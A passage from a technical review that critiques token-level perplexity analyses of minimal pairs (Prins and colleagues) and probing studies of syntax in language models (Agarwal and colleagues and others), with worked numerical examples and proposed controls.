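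In the invented example, C contributes log(200/120) = 0.51 to the right choice and B adds 0.11. The other tokens, D, F and E, subtract 0.22, 0.11 and 0.10. The sum is positive, at 0.19, so the model chooses correctly. D makes up only 2% of the total difference in perplexity, but it cancels more than 40% of C's contribution.

If D had a perplexity of 15 in the correct prompt instead of 10, the sum would be −0.21 and the model would choose the wrong prompt. The plain proportion would fall only from 90% to 86%.

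Prins and colleagues say they intend their proportions to be independent of accuracy. But they use "ΔPPL" both for the difference in perplexity between the prompts and for the sum of the absolute differences between tokens. A plain proportion of 90% means that the pivotal tokens account for 90% of that sum, which does not show how much they contributed to the model's choice.

Researchers could answer that question directly from the surprisal differences. In the original example, the pivotal tokens together contribute 0.41 to the right choice and the rest contribute −0.21. Reporting these two numbers is better than reporting a percentage of the total, which becomes meaningless when the two prompts are almost equally probable. Here, 0.41 is 211% of the overall 0.19.

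### Perplexity against surprisal

Prins and colleagues considered surprisal and decided against it. If a token has probability q in one prompt and r in the other, the two measures of change are

difference in perplexity = |1/q − 1/r| = |q − r| / (q × r)

difference in surprisal = |log q − log r| = |log(q/r)|

The product q × r in the first formula becomes tiny when the token is improbable, which makes the difference in perplexity very large. The researchers want this effect because they expect a pivotal token in the wrong place to have an exceptionally low probability. They argue that a logarithm would dampen the resulting spike and hide it.

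But any rare token can produce such a spike, whether it is pivotal or not. Suppose a rare, non-pivotal name has a probability of 0.0002 in one prompt and 0.00025 in the other. Its perplexity changes from 5,000 to 4,000, a difference of 1,000. The pivotal token has a probability of 0.005 in one prompt and 0.5 in the other, so its perplexity changes from 200 to 2, a difference of 198. The pivotal token's share of the total change is 198/1,198, or 17%.

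The differences in surprisal are 0.22 for the name and 4.61 for the pivotal token, so the pivotal token's share is 95%. This is much closer to its effect on the choice. The name makes one prompt 1.25 times as probable as the other, while the pivotal token makes one 100 times as probable. Even if these effects are in opposite directions, the prompt with the more probable pivotal token is still 80 times as probable as the other.

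The first row of the next table contains the kind of spike that Prins and colleagues want to capture. The last row swaps the roles of the two tokens from the example.

| Probabilities of the pivotal token | Probabilities of the other token | Pivotal share by perplexity | Pivotal share by surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 and 0.5 | 0.0002 and 0.00025 | 99% | 98% |
| 0.005 and 0.5 | 0.0002 and 0.00025 | 17% | 95% |
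| 0.0002 and 0.00025 | 0.005 and 0.5 | 83% | 5% |

Surprisal also shows the spike in the first row. Surprisal and perplexity disagree when one token is much rarer than the other, and perplexity then gives more weight to the rarer one. Perplexity can therefore understate the role of the pivotal tokens, as in the second row, or overstate it, as in the third. These errors are especially likely in pairs that contain unusual names or invented words.

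Prins and colleagues also prefer perplexity because they consider it a rawer measure, derived directly from the model's logits. Logits are the scores that a model computes for all possible next tokens. The model converts a logit into a probability by taking its exponential and dividing by the sum of the exponentials for all tokens. The logarithm undoes the exponential, so a token's log probability is its logit minus a number that is the same for every token at that position. By this standard, surprisal, which is the negative log probability, is a rawer measure than perplexity.

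### A ceiling on the normalized proportion

Prins and colleagues say that a normalized proportion of 1 means the pivotal tokens drive the entire difference in the right direction. But their formula averages the pivotal tokens' shares instead of adding them, so this is true only if there is a single pivotal token.

Suppose that only "herself" and "himself" change between the two prompts, and that both changes support the right choice. Their shares then add up to 1, whether they are 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.9 and 0.1. The average is 0.5 in either case. All other tokens have a share of 0, so the median is 0 as well and the normalized proportion is 0.5. With k pivotal tokens, the average can't exceed

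1/k

which gives a maximum of 0.25 for the pair about the storm and its four pivotal tokens. The plain proportion has no such limit, because it adds the shares.

Subtracting a negative median raises the result, but this doesn't raise the ceiling in practice. The median is negative only if at least half of the tokens have shares of zero or less, and every negative share reduces the total available to the pivotal tokens. If pivotal tokens make up no more than half of a prompt, this loss is at least as large as the gain from subtracting the median. The prompts about Katherine meet this condition because they have two pivotal tokens and many more than four tokens in total.

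The maximum normalized proportion can differ between pairs in one dataset. "Don't spend too much" and "Don't spend too much cash" differ only in "cash", so if that is the only pivotal token, the proportion can reach 1. The maximum is lower if the model splits a word into several tokens and each one counts as pivotal. Two models that split words differently could then get different scores even if they use the pivotal words equally.

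All this follows from the formula in the paper's appendix. A program that added the pivotal shares, or divided each result by its maximum, would avoid the problem. If the researchers' program follows the formula, a normalized proportion of 0.5 for "herself" and "himself" means that the pronouns account for the whole difference. But Prins and colleagues, who found values of up to about 0.5 on such pairs, conclude that the pronouns explain at most half of it.

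## Token-level perplexity on five tasks

Prins and colleagues used their two proportions to test four open models: Gemma3-4B, Mistral0.3-7B, Llama3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. All four were base versions, without extra training to follow instructions. Each prompt contained a pair of sentences from one of five tasks, and each sentence had a label.

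| Task | Pairs | Example | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense words | 250 | "af doi broiz oos thag plown" / "af doi broiz day thag plown" | only nonsense words / a real word |
| Animacy (BLiMP) | 1,000 | "Amanda was respected by some waitresses" / "Amanda was respected by some picture" | meaningful / nonsensical |
| Anaphor agreement (BLiMP) | 1,000 | "Katherine can't help herself" / "Katherine can't help himself" | grammatical / ungrammatical |
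| Stereotypes | 1,286 | "The poor are really ignorant about how to handle the money they ..." / the same with "rich" | stereotype / counter-stereotype |
| Ambiguity (DUST) | 2,097 | "Andrei approached the person with a green chair" / "Andrei approached the person who had a green chair" | ambiguous / unambiguous |

The stereotypes come from CrowS-Pairs, a dataset for measuring social bias in language models. Prins and colleagues wrote the nonsense pairs to check their method. Only one word in each pair means anything, so they expected that word to account for the whole difference in perplexity.

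### Results

On the nonsense pairs, the pivotal word accounted for most of the difference. However, the models' accuracy depended heavily on sentence order. It was high when the sentence made up entirely of nonsense came first and dropped when that sentence came second. Prins and colleagues still regard the check as a success because the difference remained concentrated on the pivotal word in both orders.

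In the other four tasks, the pivotal tokens influenced the difference more than any other group of tokens. The paper reports that they sometimes fully explained the difference on DUST, so the abstract's claim that they "never fully explain" it is too strong.

Accuracy and the plain proportion were not correlated across these four tasks. Prins and colleagues mention anaphor agreement and DUST as tasks on which models can be accurate without the expected concentration on pivotal tokens. They conclude that accuracy overstates linguistic skill. But the four models behaved similarly within each task, so the comparison has little more than four independent observations, and with four, a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant. The plain proportion also depends on sentence length, which differs between tasks.

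The formula limits the normalized proportion to 0.5 for pairs with two pivotal words and 1 for pairs with one. The proportion reached about 0.5 on animacy, anaphor agreement and stereotypes, whose examples have two pivotal words, and 1 on some DUST pairs, many of which have one. The nonsense pairs fit less well, because the paper lists two pivotal words for them but reports a maximum of about 0.6, above the 0.5 limit. The program may have counted only the real word.

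These maxima don't describe typical pairs. Prins and colleagues plot the normalized proportions in histograms with a logarithmic scale, so a bar for 1,000 sentences is only three times as tall as a bar for ten. The complete explanations on DUST may therefore come from a small minority of pairs. That would also explain why DUST looks bad on the plain proportion and good on the normalized one, although for any single pair the plain proportion is normally at least as high as the normalized one.

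Full stops accounted for a small part of the difference on the two BLiMP tasks in Gemma, Llama and Qwen, and for less in Mistral. On stereotypes, they contributed in all four models.

### From a scattered difference to a wrong reason

Prins and colleagues take these results to suggest that the models rely on cues other than the expected linguistic ones. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. The difference in perplexity is not confined to the pivotal tokens.
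2. If a model relied only on the expected property, the difference would be confined to them, or nearly so.
3. The model therefore doesn't rely only on the expected property.
4. It must also be using other cues.

The measurements support the claim that the difference is scattered. The ceiling on the normalized proportion doesn't undermine this, because the plain proportion has no such ceiling and also fell short.

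It is much less certain that a correct model would confine the difference to the pivotal tokens. In Prins and colleagues' own check, the nonsense pairs didn't reach 1. They suggest that nonsense words have low and unstable probabilities, so inserting one real word disturbs the predictions for its neighbours. If so, the difference can spread to other tokens without the model processing anything incorrectly. Neighbouring words can influence each other in ordinary sentences too, and the paper doesn't explain why the same spread should count against a model there.

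The conclusion about other cues needs a further argument, because a word's perplexity measures how well the model predicted it, not whether the model used it to predict anything else. If "money" becomes harder to predict under the wrong label, something earlier in the prompt has affected the prediction. That could be the combination of the label with the word "poor", which is what the researchers hoped to find. A difference at "money" is therefore no evidence that the model uses "money" as a shortcut.

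In the slides for Cinà's February 2026 talk, Prins and colleagues conclude that Mistral and Gemma have less linguistic skill than benchmarks suggest, but that both "still seem to be influenced by the right parts of the text". The results support the second conclusion better than the first.

### Later words should change too

Even a perfect model would often spread the difference over several words. Suppose that a model gives every word exactly the probability it has in real text, given the label and the preceding words. Let A be the label "stereotype" and B the label "counter-stereotype", and suppose that both are equally common. For each word w, Bayes' theorem then gives

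log P(w | A, words before) − log P(w | B, words before) = change in the log odds of A against B

The odds are the probability of label A divided by the probability of label B, given the words so far. The difference between a word's surprisal under the two labels therefore equals the amount by which the word changes the log of these odds.

The odds in this example are invented.

| Text so far | Odds of "stereotype" | Log odds | Change | Share of the total |
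|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 1 | 0 | – | – |
| "The poor" | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 14% |
| "The poor are really ignorant" | 12 to 1 | 2.48 | 2.08 | 72% |
| The whole sentence | 18 to 1 | 2.89 | 0.41 | 14% |

The pivotal word, "poor", contributes only 14%, because a sentence that begins "The poor" could still say something kind. Even a perfect model would therefore fail the test here. Prins and colleagues partly concede this for stereotypes.

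The calculation covers a single labelled sentence, but the prompts contain two, so the words of the second label also follow different text in the correct and incorrect versions. "This is its ungrammatical counterpart" makes sense after "Katherine can't help herself", but less so after "Katherine can't help himself". A good model might therefore show a difference at the label, whose words the method counts as non-pivotal.

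A similar explanation works for some of the full stops. "Amanda was respected by some picture" could continue with "editors" and become grammatical. Li and Kim define the critical region of an ungrammatical sentence as the place where no grammatical continuation remains. By that definition, this sentence becomes ungrammatical only at the full stop, so a model that had learned the rule could therefore assign the full stop a low probability. Prins and colleagues nevertheless interpret the contribution of non-pivotal tokens as a sign of unexpected cues.

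This defence is much weaker for anaphor agreement. The words "Katherine can't help" are the same in both sentences, so nearly all of the evidence about which label is right comes from the pronoun. A perfect model should therefore concentrate the difference there, apart from some effect on the second label. If models spread it widely on these pairs, they may be doing something wrong, or the design of the prompts may be responsible.

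### Copies and broken copies

Both sentences of a pair appear in the same prompt, and language models are very good at predicting repeated text. *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (2023) describes an experiment with 100 passages from spoken stories. The researchers gave GPT-2 each passage up to 15 times in a row, or as many times as fit within its input limit of 1,024 tokens. After a few presentations, its predictions were nearly perfect.

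Repetition lowers perplexity even when it makes the text worse. *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) reports that perplexity dropped significantly when researchers repeated only the last token of a text once, producing endings such as "science science".

In Prins and colleagues' prompts, the second sentence repeats the first except at the pivotal word. A model that copies the first sentence will predict the shared words well and the changed word badly, whatever the labels. The method compares prompts with the sentences in opposite orders, so each pivotal word appears once in the first sentence and once in the second, where it differs from the word a copying model would predict.

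A model that ignores the labels can therefore produce the expected concentration. As an invented example, suppose the "grammatical" label comes first, and such a model gives "herself" a probability of 0.2 in the first sentence and "himself" only 0.005. In the second sentence it mostly predicts a repetition, which leaves 0.02 for whichever pronoun was not in the first sentence. No other token changes.

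| Word | Perplexity in the correct prompt | Perplexity in the incorrect prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "herself" | 5 (first sentence) | 50 (second sentence) | 45 |
| "himself" | 50 (second sentence) | 200 (first sentence) | 150 |

The pronouns account for all of the difference, so the plain proportion is 1. Both changes favour the correct prompt, so the normalized proportion is 0.5, its maximum for two pivotal words. The model also chooses correctly, since the correct prompt is 40 times as probable. It gets the best possible result on all three measures without using the labels.

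When the "ungrammatical" label comes first, the correct prompt is the one that starts with "himself". The model now makes the wrong choice and has a normalized proportion of −0.5. Averaged over both orders, its accuracy is 50% and its normalized proportion is 0, but its plain proportion is still 1.

On the nonsense pairs, the real models' accuracy similarly depended on the order, while the difference remained concentrated on the pivotal word. Prins and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' perplexity had the right cause. But if the concentration stays when the models choose the wrong labels, it can't show that they used the labels correctly, and a broken copy is a simpler explanation for it.

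Copying can't fully explain the results on the main tasks. A model that ignored the labels would score 50% over both orders, and the models scored higher on anaphor agreement and DUST, so the labels must have had some effect there. Copying could still explain part of the concentration.

Copying can also spread the difference across tokens. A simple copying rule finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. After "af doi broiz day" in the second sentence, there is no earlier "day" to copy from, so "thag" is hard to predict even though it appeared in the first sentence. Nonsense words have such high perplexities that even a slight change at "thag" could add a lot to the total. The resulting spread would reflect how the model copies rather than which cues it uses to judge the sentences.

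### A control with neutral labels

The most direct way to measure these effects is to repeat the experiment with uninformative labels, such as "This is a sentence" and "This is another sentence". Swapping the two sentences then changes only their order, so any remaining difference must come from order and copying.

Researchers could subtract this difference in surprisal, token by token, from the one they measured with the real labels:

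effect of the labels = difference with real labels − difference with neutral labels

In the invented example, "himself" has a perplexity of 200 as a first mention and 50 as a broken copy, a surprisal difference of 1.39. If a real model showed a difference of 2.00 with informative labels and 1.39 with neutral ones, the informative labels would account for the other 0.61.

If the pivotal tokens dominate just as much with neutral labels, the published proportions provide little evidence about how models recognise grammaticality or ambiguity. If their dominance mostly disappears, the copying objection fails. The control would also show how much of the contribution from full stops is unrelated to the labels.

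Wildenburg and colleagues introduced this kind of prompt for DUST. Neither they nor Prins and colleagues report a run with neutral labels. No one else seems to have published a reply to Prins and colleagues' paper or a test of the control yet.

The nearest precedent for the control proposed here is contextual calibration (Zhao et al., 2021), which removes the content from the input but keeps the possible answers, estimates the model's bias towards particular answers, and then corrects for it. The proposed control instead keeps the sentences and removes the information in the labels. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026) discusses contextual calibration but doesn't apply it.

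Prins and colleagues could remove much of the copying problem without running any new prompts. For each wording they already have four versions:

| Version | First label and sentence | Second label and sentence | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Grammatical: "herself" | Ungrammatical: "himself" | Correct |
| B | Grammatical: "himself" | Ungrammatical: "herself" | Incorrect |
| C | Ungrammatical: "himself" | Grammatical: "herself" | Correct |
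| D | Ungrammatical: "herself" | Grammatical: "himself" | Incorrect |

They compare A with B and C with D, which reverses the order of the sentences. Comparing A with D and C with B would keep that order and swap only the labels. In both A and D, "himself" interrupts a repetition of the same sentence, so the effect of copying should largely cancel out. The imaginary model that ignores the labels would show no difference between the pronouns in A and D.

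This comparison also has weaknesses. The label words swap places and have different probabilities of their own, so the total should exclude them. A model could also copy more readily after one label than after the other. Still, it is a better test of whether labels affect pivotal words, and it uses data the researchers already have.

Katz avoids repeated sentences. His prompts end just before the answer, and he compares the surprisal of the possible answers at that position, such as the numbers 1 to 5 on a rating scale, so the text before each answer is identical. Applying this to Katherine would mean presenting a single sentence and comparing "grammatical" with "ungrammatical" as the next word. But this comparison would no longer show where in the sentence the preference arises, which is what Prins and colleagues' method is meant to show. The answers can also differ in how common they are,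 and Katz warns that such surface differences affect probabilities.

### Rare words

Word frequency can also concentrate the difference on the pivotal tokens, but not by itself. A model that used only each word's overall frequency would give "herself" the same perplexity in every prompt, so the difference would be zero. But when the context slightly changes a rare word's probability, perplexity magnifies the change. The pivotal words in the animacy task could dominate the proportions for this reason, and so could a non-pivotal word where it is the rarest.

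Frequency is a more obvious problem when researchers compare two different words in the same position. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) controls for this by comparing two grammatical sentences, one ending in a frequent noun and the other in a rare one. Frequency had no significant effect on surprisal. This weakens the claim that frequency explains results at the critical word in general, but a null result with one set of nouns doesn't rule it out for waitresses and pictures. The result also doesn't apply to perplexity, which is more sensitive to rare words.

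The frequency of whole phrases may matter more than that of single words, as it does for the string-counting model from the beginning. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) searches C4, a large collection of web text, for the part of a BLiMP sentence that makes it correct or incorrect. For some of the agreement pairs, this part runs from the subject noun to the changed verb. The researchers then sort the pairs by how often a model is likely to have seen the phrase.

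Prins and colleagues could sort their anaphor pairs in the same way. If models favoured the right pronoun only when its phrase was the more common one, string counting would explain this well, even if the whole difference in perplexity appeared at the pronoun. If they still favoured it when the wrong phrase was more common, that would be evidence against string counting.

Another solution is to measure a word that is the same in both sentences. Zhang, Gibson and Davis (2023), in *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?*, used sentences such as "Many teenagers have used Tiktok more than I have". Replacing "used" with "installed" makes the sentence odd, because people usually install an app only once. Using 32 items, they compared whole-sentence perplexity and the surprisal of the final "have".

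All four models gave the acceptable sentences a significantly lower perplexity. But for BERT and GPT-2, the surprisal of "have" did not differ significantly between the two versions. These two models may have preferred the acceptable sentence because "used" is a more common verb here than "installed", without detecting that the comparison in the other version makes no sense. With only 32 items, the test could also have missed a small effect at "have". In either case, the overall preference is not good evidence that the models processed the comparison correctly.

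*Light or Full Verb?* (2026) also measures surprisal only at words chosen in advance. It compares light verbs, which contribute little meaning of their own (like "take" in "take a walk"), with full verbs in matched sentences in three languages. In active sentences, the critical word is the noun after the verb. The statistical analysis allows for differences between sentence contexts and between verb-object combinations. Changes elsewhere in the sentence can't dilute the result because the method doesn't divide it by a total.

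Prins and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the definition of perplexity and may not extend beyond a few datasets and models. They also call for more research on how prompt wording affects the results, especially those for full stops. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) questions perplexity as a way to choose between models. It shows that a model can make a confident mistake on a long input while its average log perplexity approaches zero, and that the metric tends to favour less confident models. This bias matters less here because Prins and colleagues compare prompts within one model. They also examine individual tokens, which is useful because an average can hide a single serious mistake.

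In the Katherine example, keeping the measured word constant means comparing the surprisal of "herself" after "Katherine can't help" with its surprisal after "Robert can't help". Each sentence appears alone, without labels or a near-copy, so any difference must come from the name.

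## Whether probes predict minimal-pair accuracy

To match "herself" to the subject of "Katherine can't help herself", and not just to the nearest noun, a model has to represent the sentence's structure before it reaches the pronoun. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) used probes to look for such structure in models' activations. They reasoned that if models solve BLiMP's pairs by representing sentence structure, the models in which probes find more of it should score higher. They found almost no evidence that those models score higher.

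### Reading a tree from activations

The structure they looked for is a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In BLiMP's "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", "prints" and "Nina" depend on the verb, "The" and "vase" depend on "prints", and "of" and "every" depend on "vase". The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links between them. "Prints" is one link away from "aggravate", while "vase", though next to the verb in the sentence, is two links away. A model with access to this tree could avoid the mistake "aggravates".

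John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced the structural probe in 2019 to recover these distances. Let hᵢ be the activation for word i in one layer of the model, which is a list of numbers. The probe is a grid of numbers, B, that turns the difference between two words' activations into a shorter list, 256 numbers long in this study. The sum of the squares of that list is the predicted distance:

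predicted distance = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

For a sentence of N words, the error is the average gap between the true distances dᵢⱼ and the predicted ones, over all pairs of words:

error = (1/N²) Σ |dᵢⱼ − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²|

Training adjusts B until this error is as small as possible across many sentences. The language model itself doesn't change.

To get a tree from the predicted distances, researchers connect all the words using the links with the smallest total distance. The probe's score is the share of the correct links that this tree contains. This score is called the undirected unlabeled attachment score (UUAS) because it ignores the direction and type of each link.

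A probe can score well and still miss the link that determines the form of the verb. Suppose it predicts a distance of 0.9 between "prints" and "vase", 1.2 between "vase" and "aggravate", and 1.4 between "prints" and "aggravate". Two links are enough to connect these three words, so the tree keeps the two shortest and attaches the verb to "vase" instead of its subject, "prints". If all the other links are right, the probe scores five out of six, or 83%.

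### Two more syntax probes and a control

Agarwal and colleagues trained two other syntax probes so that their results wouldn't depend on a single design. The orthogonal structural probe rotates the activations and then rescales each dimension. Its inventors found it less prone to memorising the training trees. The head-word probe predicts which word each word depends on, so it must also learn the direction of each dependency.

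A model with generally better activations might do well on both probes and minimal pairs, even if trees play no role in its judgments. The researchers therefore added a control probe that predicts how far apart two words are in GloVe, an older system that gives each word the same list of numbers in every context. They compared only words with the same part of speech, so that differences in part of speech couldn't help the control probe.

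To check the control, the researchers had GPT-4o write ten sentences for each of 500 words. After the control's transformation, the activations for a word barely varied between its ten sentences, which they take as evidence that the control removes context. But a transformation that shrank all activations would also pass this check. Comparing the variation between sentences for the same word with the variation between words would have been more convincing.

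The researchers trained all the probes on about 40,000 newspaper sentences with trees from an automatic parser. They subtracted each word's initial, context-free activation from its later ones to reduce the influence of word meaning. For the structural and head-word probes, they trained one probe per layer and kept the best.

### Results from 32 models

The study covers 32 open models with between 14 million and 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5 and several versions of Llama. For each model, Agarwal and colleagues measured its accuracy on BLiMP and the average score of each probe on BLiMP's correct sentences. They then fitted a straight line to the 32 results:

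BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score + error

The table shows the slope β₁ for BLiMP as a whole and for three of its 13 groups of contrasts, with p-values in brackets. The p-values for the groups are corrected for testing 13 groups. The control has two rows because the researchers trained it once on the layers they had selected for the structural probe and once on those they had selected for the head-word probe.

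| Probe | All of BLiMP | Anaphor agreement | Subject–verb agreement | Irregular forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 (0.117) | 0.165 (0.019) | −0.108 (1.0) | −0.046 (1.0) |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 (0.157) | 0.173 (0.002) | −0.119 (1.0) | −0.093 (1.0) |
| Head-word | 0.000 (0.998) | 0.102 (1.0) | −0.205 (1.0) | −0.120 (1.0) |
| Control, structural layers | 0.127 (0.165) | 0.025 (1.0) | −0.343 (0.178) | 0.287 (0.009) |
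| Control, head-word layers | 0.043 (0.031) | 0.004 (1.0) | 0.008 (1.0) | 0.078 (0.568) |

No syntax probe significantly predicted accuracy on BLiMP as a whole. Based on the structural probe's slope, a model with a tree score ten percentage points higher would be only 1.3 points more accurate. The only significant predictor was a control probe, and its slope was tiny. All three syntax probes had negative slopes on subject–verb agreement, where one would expect a tree to be most useful.

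Syntax probes predicted accuracy only for anaphor agreement, the type of contrast in "Katherine can't help herself". The control did not predict accuracy there, and including it in the regression left the structural probe's slope almost unchanged at 0.168. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the result is spurious because the control achieved a similar fit, but that fit was on irregular forms, such as "Aaron broke the unicycle" against "Aaron broken the unicycle".

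The control's success on irregular forms may not be an accident either, because choosing "broke" over "broken" requires knowledge of particular words, which is close to what the control measures. That success is therefore weak evidence that isolated correlations like the one for anaphor agreement are meaningless.

There are better reasons to doubt that trees explain the anaphor result. These pairs have only one noun before the pronoun, so a model can solve them without a tree. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that most models score close to the maximum on these pairs, which could have produced the correlation artificially.

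### The link that decides the pair

An average over all links could hide a relationship that exists for the link that matters. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked at four sets of BLiMP pairs that are difficult for models, and at the one link that determines which sentence in each pair is correct. In "The guests who conceal every waiter donate", this is the link between "guests" and "donate". If the model relies on this link, the probe should tend to find it when the model prefers the correct sentence and miss it when the model does not.

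In three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched only 40% to 60% of the time for most models. What counts as a low match rate depends on how often each outcome occurs. If the probe finds the link in a share p of the sentences and the model prefers the right sentence in a share q of the pairs, two unrelated outcomes will match at a rate of

p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

With p and q both at 60%, the match rate expected by chance is 52%, so a rate of 40% to 60% is about chance level. But with both at 90%, the chance rate is 82%, so a high match rate in an easier set would not show that the model uses the link. Cohen's kappa would make the four sets comparable because it corrects for chance agreement.

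The researchers also compared the full tree scores of sentences from pairs that a model got right with those from pairs it got wrong. Only eight of BLiMP's 67 sets had at least five models, out of 32, with significantly higher tree scores for the pairs they got right. In the other sets, more than 85% of the total, the two distributions overlap substantially for most models, according to the paper.

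This comparison has little statistical power where models do well. A model that gets 97% of 1,000 pairs right leaves only 30 wrong pairs to compare with the rest. Sentences from one template also have similar trees, so their scores may vary too little for a difference to show. The results for the deciding link are more informative because they come from sets in which models make many mistakes.

### Explaining the mismatch

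The overall result may be weak because the models' accuracies on BLiMP as a whole vary little, from roughly 78% to 86%. The structural probe's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.07 to 0.57, so the data are compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one. The true uncertainty is even larger, because many of the models come from the same families and aren't independent.

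For subject–verb agreement, the same calculation gives a correlation of −0.20 with an interval from −0.51 to 0.16, so a strong positive relationship is unlikely. The results for the deciding link compare sentences within the same model, so lack of variation between models can't explain them either.

The probes may also miss structure that the models have. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) tested structural probes on 80,000 artificial sentences and found that the probes favour links between nearby words. In simple sentences with adverbs between subject and verb, a distance of three words lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probes tend to link the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys". The probes still recovered trees much better than the raw activations did.

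Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the probes learned this bias from their training text, in which most links connect neighbouring words. They also mention that models may encode syntax non-linearly, which a linear probe would distort, or may fail to encode it properly.

Another of their findings could explain why a probe and a model fail on different sentences. The probe found the subject–verb link less often when the noun in between had the same number as the subject, as in "The key to the cabinet". These sentences are easier for a model that has to choose a verb form, because both nouns call for the same verb.

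In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) calculated separate scores for 42 types of link. In BERT, three properties explained 74% of the differences in score between types: how far apart the linked words usually are, how much this distance varies, and how diverse the words that others depend on are. They estimate that doubling every distance for a type of link lowers its score by about 17 percentage points. The pattern was similar in four other models.

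Probes recover fixed expressions well but do badly on links between clauses, such as the one between "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". An overall tree score averages over all these relations, so a model could have a high score without representing the links that matter for a particular contrast.

It is also possible that models represent the relevant structure in a form other than a dependency tree. To choose between "donate" and "donates", a model only needs to store whether the subject is singular or plural until it reaches the verb. It could do this even if the distances between its activations did not resemble distances in a tree.

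Linguists draw dependency trees in different ways. In "The plays about art have alarmed Mitchell", the verb "have" agrees with "plays", but the scheme that Agarwal and colleagues used links "plays" to "alarmed" instead. They had to leave out such sentences when they studied the link that determines which sentence in a pair is correct, so the two agreement sets shrank from 1,000 pairs each to 236 and 345.

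Finally, the models may not use a tree when choosing between the sentences. Hand-written rules that ignore sentence structure averaged 84% on BLiMP, so a model could reach a typical score in this study with heuristics. In that case, even a perfect measure of a model's syntax might not predict its accuracy.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that probing doesn't reliably reveal models' syntactic knowledge, and recommend tests like BLiMP as the "gold standard". This assumes that a correct preference reflects syntactic knowledge, which BLiMP accuracy alone doesn't establish. When a probe score and a benchmark score disagree, either could be a poor measure of syntax.

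The researchers acknowledge that they tested only English, that other types of probe might give different results, and that they lacked the computing power for models above 8 billion parameters. They suggest repeating the study in languages with richer agreement or freer word order, such as Turkish. Freer word order would also help separate distance in the sentence from distance in the tree.

### Probes trained on the pairs themselves

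Probes can also learn to recognise the correct sentence of a pair without a tree. *Decoding Probing* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an early example, trained a classifier on each of the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL. For each of BLiMP's 67 contrasts, the classifier learned to label sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical from the activation at the last token. On average, the score came within 1% of its maximum after about 14 layers for syntactic contrasts, 16 for contrasts in word form, and 20 for contrasts that involve both syntax and meaning.

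These classifiers learn from BLiMP's labels, so they can pick up any word that happens to appear mostly with one label. In one set, "There was a rug disappearing" is correct and "There was every rug disappearing" is not. A classifier trained on many such pairs can succeed by learning only that "every" appears in the bad sentence. Comparing a language model's probabilities avoids this problem because the model never trains on the labels.

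Bhattacharya, Zouhar and Bojar (2022), in *Sentence Ambiguity, Grammaticality and Complexity Probes*, had already shown how common such cues are. They gave a classifier only weighted word counts, which carry no information about word order, and it was still accurate on many BLiMP contrasts, including 19 of the 26 syntactic ones. They concluded that BLiMP is unsuitable for probing grammaticality.

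He and colleagues partly dealt with this problem by running the same test on averaged GloVe vectors, which also contain no word order. GloVe scored above 0.9 on 26 of the 67 contrasts, and the researchers excluded these from their analysis of GPT-2 XL's layers. However, a contrast on which GloVe scored 0.85 would stay in, and the cues that helped GloVe could also help the classifier for GPT-2 XL. Subtracting GloVe's score from GPT-2 XL's would show more clearly what the model adds.

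Bhattacharya and colleagues trained probes to distinguish 461 image captions with ambiguous verbs from 461 randomly chosen captions. Probes using BERT's activations did better than the 50% expected by chance but, again, no better than word counts. The researchers conclude that the models don't encode ambiguity well. Their evidence is limited, because the two groups of captions weren't minimal pairs and nobody had checked that the random captions were unambiguous. The experiment does show that beating chance isn't enough to show that a model encodes ambiguity. This also applies to later results, such as Karamolegkou and colleagues' 90% accuracy at decoding ambiguity.

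More recent studies make it harder for probes to exploit such cues. Li and Kim fitted probes to one grammatical contrast and tested them on others. Their probes transferred across a broad range of contrasts, whereas a probe that had only learned to reject "every" would be useless for subject–verb agreement. They also subtracted each token's average activation from its individual activations, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising the token. Wang and colleagues trained their probe on randomly damaged sentences and used BLiMP only for testing, so the probe couldn't learn cues from BLiMP's templates.

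### Information that is present but may not be used

A successful probe shows that a simple calculation can recover a property from a model's activations, at least for sentences like those in the test. If a suitable baseline does worse, the activations contain information the baseline lacks. It doesn't follow that the model uses this information to produce its output, or even that it has itself worked out the property.

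For example, a probe might correctly predict "feminine" from a model's activation for "Katherine". But the activation may only identify the name, and the probe could have learned from its training examples which names are feminine. This explanation would be less likely if the probe also predicted gender correctly for names that weren't in those examples.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest a gap between the information in a model's activations and the information it uses. On BLiMP, their probe picked the correct sentence more often than the models' probabilities did. For some pairs, then, the probe must have found the right answer in the activations even though the model gave the incorrect sentence a higher probability. The model may not have used this information, or something else may have outweighed it, such as a more likely message in the incorrect sentence. Across sentences, the probe's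 scores correlated only weakly with the models' probabilities.

In the same study, a probe limited to about ten selected neurons, 0.01% of the total, still worked well on BLiMP. Probes limited to randomly chosen neurons did worse but also had some success. Information about grammaticality is apparently so widespread that finding it in particular neurons is little evidence that those neurons affect the output.

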